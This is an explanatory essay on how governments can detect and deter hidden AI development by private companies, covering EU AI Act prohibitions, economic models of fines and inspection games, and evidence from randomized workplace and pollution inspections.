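# Enforcing AI regulation against private developers: inspections, lawsuits, penalties and hidden development

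## What counts as hidden AI development, and which systems are actually prohibited?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence largely by regulating the private companies that build it, and those companies hold most of the information about it. Enforcement means finding out when a company has broken a rule and imposing a consequence. This is especially hard when development is hidden, meaning that a company conceals the building, testing or use of an AI system from an authority entitled to know about it.

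The words "entitled to know" matter in that definition because companies keep many things secret for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer that tells nobody about a new model breaks no rule unless a law requires it to disclose the model. Whether development counts as hidden therefore depends on what the law forbids and what it requires companies to disclose.

Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Statutes identify frontier developers mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several US state laws apply above 10^26 operations, and the strictest EU duties generally begin at 10^25.

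### How a frontier model is made, and what an outsider can see

A developer starts by collecting a very large body of text, code and images. It then runs a learning algorithm over that data on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, usually for weeks or months, to produce the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Further rounds of training turn this raw model into one that follows instructions. Staff test what it can do and what harm it could help someone do. The company may then use the model internally to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the company releases the model by giving customers access through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. In practice, these stages overlap. Developers test during training, and staff may use one version while the next is still being trained.

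After release, anyone can question a model and study its answers, but earlier stages are much harder to observe. Outsiders can detect a large data centre from its buildings, electricity use and chip purchases, but not what its chips are computing. Testing leaves no outside trace unless the company publishes results or brings in an external evaluator. Internal use may be the least visible stage, since the machines that serve customers can also serve the company's own engineers. A rule that applies only at release is therefore the easiest to enforce, but it takes effect after most of the work is done.

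### Four kinds of hidden development

The simplest kind of hidden development is undeclared training at an undeclared site, meaning a data centre or laboratory that the authority does not know about. Suppose a company has told its regulator about three data centres and trains a large model in a fourth. A right to inspect the first three does not help the authority find the fourth. For that it needs information from outside the company's filings, such as chip sales, power consumption or a tip from an employee.

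Undeclared work at a declared site poses a different problem. A company might tell the regulator that a building is used for serving customers while some of the chips in it are training a new model. The regulator knows where the site is but lacks a trustworthy record of how the chips have been used, so the remedy is technical checks on the hardware and access to logs.

In concealed internal use, the authority may know about both the site and the model, but not how the developer is using the model. A developer might describe a model as still in testing when its engineers already use it every day to design the successor. An inspector walking through the data centre would find nothing odd, but usage records and staff interviews would reveal more.

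The last kind is the withheld or false report. For example, a company's testers might find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and the company might leave that finding out of the report it owes the authority. This looks much like ordinary corporate fraud, and the usual tools against fraud are suited to it: comparing documents, repeating the tests independently, punishing false statements and protecting employees who object.

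A single scheme can combine several of these. A company that trains a model at a secret site will probably also file a false report, which may be easier to prove than the training.

An inspection is an examination that a public authority carries out under legal powers, on site or remotely. An audit is an examination by an independent outside party, often one that the company chooses and pays. A lawsuit is a claim that a government, company or private person brings before a court, which can award money or order someone to do something or to stop. A penalty is a legal sanction for a violation, most often a fine.

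### Bans and duties

A ban forbids a system or certain activities involving it, while a duty leaves the system lawful but requires the company to disclose, test or report something about it. A company that wants a banned system can have it only by hiding it or moving somewhere the ban does not apply. Hiding gains a company less under a duty, because it can have its system openly if it accepts the cost, delay and embarrassment of complying. An authority enforcing a ban must show that the system exists and that the company did the forbidden thing with it. For a reporting duty, the authority must often show what the company knew and left out, which depends on facts internal to the company.

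Nearly all the binding rules on frontier models impose duties rather than prohibitions. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Laws in California, New York and Illinois likewise require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. None of these laws sets a capability level above which a company may not train a model.

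Some duties come close to a ban in practice. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can in serious cases ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses to give the Office information or access to a model can be fined. In Illinois, from 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The AI Office can go further, because it can take a model off the market even if the company objects and has filed everything on time. But it can only use this power on one model at a time, and it has to know enough about that model to justify doing so.

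### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The EU does have a list of outright bans, in Article 5 of the AI Act. The original eight took effect on 2 February 2025. In the summary given by the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), they cover AI systems that:

- use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely;
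- exploit vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm;
- score people on their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
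- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sort people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions for certain searches and threats.

Article 5 defines each prohibited practice by its purpose, technique or effect, not by training compute or general capability, so it does not prohibit a frontier model merely for being powerful.

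The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The press calls the typical product a "nudification" app. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

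These new bans apply to a provider, the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, if the system is intended to produce such material. They also apply if producing it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. An ordinary image generator could meet this second test. A deployer, a person or organisation using the system professionally, is banned only from using it for the purpose of making the material.

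The safeguards test makes the ban harder to enforce because regulators need information that providers hold. The regulation's preamble lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A regulator can try prompts on a public website, but it is much harder to learn from outside whether the provider cleaned its data or corrects misuse when users report it.

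### Building a system, or only selling and using it?

Article 5 prohibits placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but not building them. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. According to the European Commission's guidelines, developers may therefore experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the new ban should likewise not stop providers from developing the technical capabilities of systems that generate or manipulate images. A company that builds a nudification system and keeps it in the laboratory has not violated Article 5, although other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to its work.

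A developer cannot escape a ban simply by having no customers, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Commission's example is a public authority that builds a scoring system in-house and deploys it to predict benefit fraud. The research exclusion also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A town that wanted to test facial recognition in the streets at carnival, even on volunteers, would have to comply with the Act's requirements or use one of its special testing regimes.

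During the laboratory phase, a company usually has nothing to hide under Article 5, because the work is lawful. It has a reason to hide what it is doing once staff start using the system for its real purpose, and it can go on describing that use as testing. The same people may be running the same software on the same machines before and after the change, so an authority would have to prove the change from records of what they used it for.

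### The bans in practice

A year after Article 5's original bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the sources disagree on when enforcement could start. The Forum gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 and adds that member states were still designating the national authorities that would enforce the bans.

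NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the day the ban began to apply. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. Together the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep such tools from spreading.

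One day is far too short to test the ban, and a site that is still online has not necessarily broken the law, because the ban on non-consensual imagery does not cover pictures made with the depicted person's explicit consent. The researchers warned that the sites had no meaningful safeguards. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) wrote more cautiously in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that outsiders cannot verify the safeguards. Secrecy did not keep these sites running on 2 December, since they advertise to the public and their traffic is measurable. When a developer conceals its system, the authority faces the same difficulties of proof and jurisdiction, and must also detect the system.

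### Could the list grow to cover dangerous capabilities?

Only new legislation can change Article 5. In its 2026 report, the European Commission said it would propose adding a new practice only if the practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other EU law does not fully cover it. Most member states at a meeting on the issue saw no need for changes yet. One suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, which would have brought the list closer to the risks people associate with frontier models. The Commission thought existing law seemed to cover those risks sufficiently and marked the idea for further monitoring. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed further prohibitions. The Commission counted those who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, so the figure is a poor measure of support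 for a longer one.

Bans on training certain highly capable systems remain proposals, mainly from outside government. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, has proposed an international agreement that would restrict large training runs. Under such a rule, the training run itself would be a violation, months before outsiders had any product to examine.

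## When does a penalty deter a firm that expects to stay hidden?

Training a forbidden model in secret is a gamble. If nobody finds out, the company has the model and whatever it earns, but if the authority finds out, the company pays a penalty and may lose the model. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker published a way of analysing such choices, and most later work on deterrence is either an extension or a criticism of it.

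Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of that essay, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Suppose an offence brings income Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the chance of conviction is p. The expected utility of the offence is then p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much a sum of money is worth to the offender.

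A penalty deters a firm that cares only about its average profit if the firm can expect no net gain from violating the rule. Let B be what the firm gains by violating the rule instead of complying, F the penalty, and p the probability of detection, meaning the chance that the authority finds and proves the violation. If the firm keeps its gain when the authority catches it, violating brings B − pF on average, so the penalty deters the firm if pF ≥ B. If the firm also forfeits the gain, violating brings (1 − p)B − pF on average, so the penalty deters the firm if p ≥ B/(B + F).

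AI companies often forfeit only part of what they gain from a violation. An authority may be able to make a company withdraw a model, and a court can order it to give up the profits of the violation (disgorgement). Neither remedy takes back what the engineers learned or the customers the company won in the meantime. If the authority recovers a share s of the gain B, the condition for deterrence becomes p(F + sB) ≥ B.

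### An invented example

Suppose secret training would bring a company $2 billion, and the fine is 3% of its $30 billion turnover, or $0.9 billion. If the company keeps the gain, even certain detection leaves it $1.1 billion ahead. If it forfeits the whole gain, the probability of detection must reach 2/2.9, or 69%, to deter it. If it forfeits half, it loses $1.9 billion when caught, so even certain detection leaves it $0.1 billion ahead. Detection can deter this company only if the authority recovers at least 55% of the gain.

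California's law on frontier models caps the penalty at $1 million. Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. With a $1 million cap, p must exceed 99.9% to deter the company, even if it forfeits everything.

The calculation also runs the other way, from a probability of detection to the fine that would deter:

| Probability of detection | Fine needed if the firm keeps the $2 billion | Fine needed if it forfeits the $2 billion |
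|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 billion | $38 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| 30% | $6.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

Forfeiture always lowers the fine needed to deter a firm by exactly the size of the firm's gain. That reduction is most of the fine when the chance of detection is 90%, but only a small part of it when the chance is 5%. A firm that expects to stay hidden places itself near the top of the table, where forfeiture adds little and only an enormous fine would deter it.

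Becker found enormous fines attractive because detection costs money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. If offenders care only about the average penalty, society can save by lowering p and raising the fine in proportion. But the fine soon exceeds what anyone can pay. At 1% detection, deterring the company in the example would take a fine of $200 billion, nearly seven times its turnover.

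Much smaller probabilities are enough to deter a firm that has little to gain from breaking the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case under India's data protection law. Complying costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, while a failure that the regulator detects and sanctions costs it 2.5 billion in penalties and an assumed 1 billion in lost reputation. Compliance is then cheaper once the joint probability of breach and detection reaches about 3%. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect matters more than the size of the fine. That is right for a firm that only wants to save on compliance costs, but a frontier developer may want a lead over its competitors, in which case both the fine and the detection rate can be too low to deter it.

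A fine that is too low may even do harm. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the environmental lawyer Faure, who warned of a "perverse learning effect" in which a polluter that pays too little learns it can afford to break the rule.

### What more inspections add

Suppose one visit to a data centre has a 10% chance of finding a violation there. The chance that twelve independent visits all miss it is 0.9¹², or 28%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 72%. That is just enough to deter the company in the example, provided it forfeits its gain. Eleven visits would be slightly too few. Twelve would also be too few if the authority could prove only four in five of the violations it found, because p would then be 57%.

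The visits also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Inspectors who check the same records each time will keep missing the same things. If inspectors never notice half of all violations, and each visit has a 0.2 probability of finding a violation from the other half, the average visit still succeeds one time in ten, but twelve visits now find a violation only 47% of the time.

Inspecting declared sites, however often, cannot detect work at an undeclared one. Since the firm chooses where to put the forbidden work, frequent inspection of known data centres gives it a reason to use an unknown one. The deterrents there are the chance of discovery by other means and the expense of hiding. If a secret site costs an extra $0.5 billion, the firm's gain falls from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, and the probability of discovery needed to deter it falls from 69% to about 63%.

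Formal work on AI audits tends to assume that the model is not hidden. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an operator has really removed the influence of certain data from an AI model. More intense audits detect more but cost more. An operator that fails an audit pays a fine and must remove the data's influence properly, which reduces the model's performance. The paper assumes that the auditor already knows the model's relevant characteristics, for instance from a public registry, but a hidden model would have no registry entry.

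### When the authority also has a choice

Becker treated p, the probability of being caught, as a number that policy sets. In practice, an authority decides how often to inspect, and it inspects less when it expects to find nothing. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that economists had mistakenly treated an opponent who responds to others' choices as a fixed probability. He called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he saw a footprint.

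His alternative is the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out a simple form of it. A firm decides whether to violate, and an authority decides at the same time whether to inspect. An inspection always reveals a violation if there is one. Inspecting costs the authority k, and catching a violator earns it r, which is larger than k.

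In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the authority chooses at random whether to inspect and the firm chooses at random whether to comply, each with a particular probability. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the authority always inspects, the firm complies and the inspections waste money. If the authority then stops inspecting, the firm violates and inspections become worthwhile again.

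If the company from the example forfeits its gain on detection and the authority inspects with probability y, violating brings the company (1 − y)B − yF on average, and complying brings zero. The company is willing to randomize between violating and complying only if the two payoffs are equal, which gives y = B/(B + F), or 69%. If the company violates with probability x, inspecting brings the authority xr − k on average, where r is the value it places on a catch and k is the cost of an inspection. Not inspecting brings zero, so the authority is willing to randomize only if x = k/r. If an inspection costs $5 million and the authority values a catch at $50 million, the company violates 10% of the time.

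Doubling the fine to $1.8 billion lowers the inspection rate to 53% but leaves the violation rate at 10%, because the violation rate equals k/r, which doesn't depend on B or F. The higher fine makes firms more cautious at first, but the authority then inspects less and violations return to their earlier level. Tsebelis proved this for the general two-by-two game and applied it to regulated industries. Rewarding compliance also fails to reduce violations, because the authority again inspects less.

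Violations in this game fall when inspections cost the authority less or when it gains more from catching a violator. If remote access to a data centre's logs cut the cost of an inspection to $2.5 million, violations would fall to 5%. They would fall by the same amount if the authority valued a catch twice as much. On Tsebelis's account, a legislature that wants fewer violations should therefore worry less about the size of the fine and more about the authority's incentive to inspect.

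*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models inspections that catch a violator only with a certain probability. The game's usual result then holds only if the expected fine during an inspection exceeds the profit from the violation, a condition that hidden development can easily break. If a single inspection had a one in ten chance of catching a violation, the company in the example would violate even if it knew that the inspector was coming.

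### Promising to inspect

Tsebelis's result depends on the authority not committing to an inspection rate in advance. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the authority announces that it will inspect with probability 70% and does so whatever it expects to find. Violating would then cost the company $30 million on average, so it always complies, whereas before it violated one time in ten.

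The size of the fine also matters again. If the budget allows only a 40% inspection rate, a $0.9 billion fine doesn't deter the firm, but a fine above $3 billion does. A higher penalty can make up for fewer inspections, as Becker thought, as long as the authority carries out the inspections it promised.

An authority can commit to an inspection rate without revealing the dates. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) studied an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and decides when to make them using a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds. With three visits in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 22%. The inspected party counts the visits, obeys the law while any remain, and violates it in every period after the last one. An authority should therefore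 avoid a small annual quota of visits that companies can track.

A commitment to inspect is hard to keep. If it works, inspectors find nothing, and whoever funds them will ask why the visits continue. Von Stengel acknowledges that an inspector with no way to bind himself would stop. A statute that sets a minimum number of inspections, or a public random draw, would make it harder to stop quietly.

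Without commitment, the outcome can be worse than a steady 10% of violations. In *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Franckx (2002) considered an agency for which an inspection costs more than it gains by catching even the worst offender. That agency never inspects, and firms spend nothing on compliance, however large the statutory fine. Where inspection is worth the cost, Franckx found that small changes in fines leave compliance unchanged but large ones can shift it, which partly supports both sides of the dispute.

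Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares an enforcer who commits in advance with one who waits to see how much non-compliance there is before responding. Waiting can make sense when an offence is visible and the enforcer can still repair the harm. It helps little against a secret training run, which the enforcer cannot see.

Ishikawa and Fontanari give another argument for high penalties. In their simulations, firms and inspectors copy peers who are doing better, and chance fluctuations in finite populations tend to eliminate violations when penalties are high. Penalties only slightly above the gain from a violation also work, while intermediate ones work least well. When inspectors are very scarce, however, the size of the penalty makes no difference. It is unclear whether these results apply to frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers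 and a company cannot copy a violation that its rival has kept secret.

### Rivals in a race

So far B has been a fixed sum, but in a race it depends on what competitors are doing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an idealised game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe work moves a company forward by 1 unit and unsafe work by 1.5. Unsafe work has the higher payoff in every round, whatever the other company does, and its drawback comes only later, as accumulated risk. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and over nine rounds a company that always chooses unsafe work gets 4.5 units further than one that always chooses safe work.

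Suppose the $2 billion gain becomes $6 billion if a rival is secretly violating the rule, because an honest company would then lose its customers. The probability of detection needed to deter the company rises from 69% to 87%, and inspectors would have to make twenty monthly visits instead of twelve. Mere suspicion that a rival is cheating is enough to create this problem, and the company has no good way to check when development is secret. Credible inspection of one company therefore also helps deter the others, because it gives them less reason to think that complying will leave them behind.

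*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyzes the same problem between states that have agreed to restrain AI development. Under its assumed payoffs, a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But racing remains an equilibrium, so two states that each expect the other to race will both do so. A state that cheats anyway also still succeeds 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing that to 10% would require detection to work about six times as fast. A government that mainly fears the consequences of a single secret system therefore needs far more detection than one that only wants to make cheating unprofitable on average.

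### The people who decide

The people who make a company's decisions may stand to gain and lose quite different amounts from the company itself. In the example, a $5 billion fine would deter the company if the probability of detection were at least 29%. An executive who would receive $50 million in shares if the secret project succeeded, and would lose those shares and a further $10 million in salary if the authority exposed it, would be deterred only at 83% or higher. Between those figures, the shareholders would want the company to comply and the executive would not. An employee can also be easier to deter than the company. An engineer on a fixed salary gains little from the violation and may refuse to risk a career for it.

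Personal liability is meant to close the gap. If the executive also faced a prison term that she would pay $100 million to avoid, a probability of 31% would deter her. Becker measured the cost of prison by the prisoner's lost earnings and the value he places on his lost freedom, so a given sentence costs more for people who earn more outside. A company may find ways to compensate a manager for a fine, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for her. However, prison costs the public money, while a fine raises revenue.

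Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* argues for criminal offences on the ground that damages only move money between two parties.

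The same article points out the difficulty that criminal law generally requires a person with a guilty mind. In a large company, many people make parts of a decision and few of them know all of it. Suppose the authority has a 50% chance of proving that the company violated the rule and, if it succeeds, a 40% chance of proving that this executive knew. Her probability of punishment is then only 20%, and the prison term no longer deters her. Heavy personal penalties also give managers who are already involved a stronger reason to keep the secret.

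### Mistaken firms and mistaken authorities

Deterrence depends on the firm's own estimate of p, even if that estimate is wrong. In the example, a firm that puts its risk of detection at 50% when the true figure is 72% will go ahead, and the authority will probably catch and punish it. Firms that hide something have a particular reason to be optimistic about avoiding detection, because they know every precaution they have taken but little about what the authority has noticed.

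Firms are more likely to make such errors when a law is new. No cases were announced in the first year of the EU's prohibitions, so firms had no record from which to estimate their chances of being caught. Early, well-publicised cases should therefore deter more than later ones of the same size, but only if the penalties are large enough that firms do not conclude that violations bring only small penalties.

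Not every firm calculates in this way. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* distinguishes firms that break rules because they lack information from well-informed firms with bad intentions. Guidance may be enough for the first group, but it argues that the second requires dissuasive penalties and a credible threat of enforcement. *Cooperation, deterrence, and the ecology of regulatory enforcement* looks for conditions under which agencies and firms keep cooperating despite the short-term temptation to evade. Such cooperation depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other again, and a company that thinks one secret project will decide its market may care little about the regulator's goodwill afterwards.

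If authorities sometimes penalize compliant firms by mistake, firms gain less by complying. When firms keep their gains, deterrence then requires (p − e)F ≥ B, where e is the chance of a wrongful penalty. At the $20 billion fine in the table, a 5% error rate raises the necessary probability of detection from 10% to 15% and gives a compliant firm an expected loss of $1 billion from wrongful fines. Raising fines to make up for rare detection therefore also raises the cost of errors.

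Some error is unavoidable when a regulator judges a model from a limited number of tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) identifies which requirements can, in principle, keep out non-compliant providers without excluding compliant ones. Some attractive requirements fail, including a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users, because providers can game them. The paper proposes putting the burden of proof on the provider, but acknowledges that this could raise the cost of entering the market and favour large incumbents. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada found that an inspector who announces procedures in advance can still induce legal behaviour when false alarms are possible, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

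### Certainty against severity

In Becker's formula, a 10% rise in the probability of punishment deters an offender who cares only about the average outcome as much as a 10% rise in its size. People with experience of courts have long believed that probability matters more. Becker quotes Lord Shawness, a British judge who considered certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment". Becker also cites two studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that compared rates of seven serious crimes across US states. They usually found that the probability of conviction affected crime rates more than the punishment did.

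Becker concluded from this that criminals must like risk, because someone who dislikes risk would respond more to a larger punishment than to a proportionally larger chance of it. If he is right, the finding may not carry over to companies, whose shareholders and lenders often dislike large gambles. But offenders may instead be ignoring penalties they never expect to face, in which case the finding applies very well to a firm that is confident of staying hidden.

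Two decades later, Tsebelis reviewed the literature and considered the effect of enforcement frequency established, but not the effect of penalty size. Some studies found less crime where penalties were higher and others found more, perhaps because legislators raise penalties when crime increases. He took the lack of a clear effect as indirect support for his game, but it is equally consistent with penalties deterring crime and the data being too poor to show it. All of this evidence is old, and most of it concerns burglars and robbers, so it is a weak guide to how an AI company would behave.

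Raising F can also lower p because, as Becker noted, judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very harsh. In the example, a 50% chance of a $4 billion fine deters the company. If raising the fine to $20 billion made officials and courts so cautious that the chance fell below 10%, the larger fine would deter less than the smaller one.

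## What have inspections and fines achieved in other industries?

Early studies of the certainty and severity of punishment mostly dealt with street crime. Research on companies is newer and in one respect better, because some regulators have chosen whom to inspect by lottery. This avoids two problems with studying ordinary inspections. Inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit are more dangerous than average, and injuries there tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

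### Workplace inspections drawn by lot

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Each control was in the same industry and region as the inspected workplace it was paired with and, if there were several candidates, was the closest in number of employees. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can show injuries rising after a visit when only the record-keeping has changed.

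Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the controls, and the cost of claims fell 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Levine told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, against 5.6% of the controls. He and his colleagues found no effect on employment, payroll or sales, although their estimate for sales was consistent with anything from a fall of 8% to a rise of 9%.

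The sample consisted of single-site firms in dangerous trades in one state. Levine also pointed out that the method cannot measure how the threat of an inspection affects uninspected firms, a limit that matters more for deterrence. If the control firms were taking care because they might be selected next, the comparison understates the programme's effect.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries involving time off work over four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected,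 and 24% of the others were inspected within three years, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of an inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 3% figure is the safer guide because the researchers had committed to it in advance. Since an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, even a small effect makes inspections good value.

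However, neither study tested concealment. Anyone who walks in can see a missing guardrail, and the regulator already knew about every firm in both samples.

### What publicity adds

Each year OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover, so most employers will learn about enforcement from what happens to others, if they learn about it at all. In 2009 OSHA's regional offices adopted a common rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cut-off, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest.

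Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. OSHA did not announce the cut-off publicly, so firms with penalties just above it should resemble those just below it except for the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. A 2017 draft of the paper cited earlier research which found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%. In the published version, Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release, which would cost about $700,000 at $3,400 each.

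Fear of fines alone cannot easily explain an effect this large, because the fines did not change at the cut-off. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared their own workers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that violations fell only in areas with strong unions, where employees could use the publicity to demand better conditions.

An AI developer's engineers, customers and investors might put similar pressure on it after a published violation. But the press releases described violations that an inspector had already found. Publicity can increase the effect of an inspection only if the inspector finds a violation.

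### Two experiments in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had severe penalties for polluters but poor information about their pollution. In the mid-1990s its Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 industrial plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 a court therefore required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plants hired and paid. An audit often sold for less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

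*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on half of a sample of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), while other plants paid an average of 24,000. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

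Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, while independent readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. This was not because the auditors were better, since some firms worked under both arrangements at once and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants covered by the new rules.

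Six months after the last audits, average pollution was then 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when their readings are capped. The experiment introduced its changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped just when the bonus for accuracy began.

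In the same years the team also tested more frequent inspections by the Board's own staff. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, 481 of 960 plants received one guaranteed visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This added about three visits a year to each plant, on average, and more than doubled the number of inspections. But compliance rose only slightly, according to the 2018 paper of the same title by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

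In the auditor experiment, 44% of independent readings at ordinary plants exceeded the limit, so an inspector sent to almost any plant had a good chance of finding a breach. But the Board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and the random visits found fewer of those than the visits the Board chose itself. The added inspections therefore raised the probability of detection, while the penalty for an ordinary breach stayed small.

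When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it suspected most up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspecting a plant the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison, but it complicates the game theorists' case for random inspection. Companies can't easily anticipate random inspections, but many of those visits achieve little. A regulator can reasonably combine the two approaches, with most visits going to its main suspects and some to everyone else.

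Even when the Board chose which plants to visit, it had poor information about which ones were polluting, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This fits the result of the auditor experiment, which added no new penalties for plants. The Board could already close plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. Once it began receiving accurate reports, the worst polluters had reason to expect it to use those powers against them.

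### Volkswagen: passing the test

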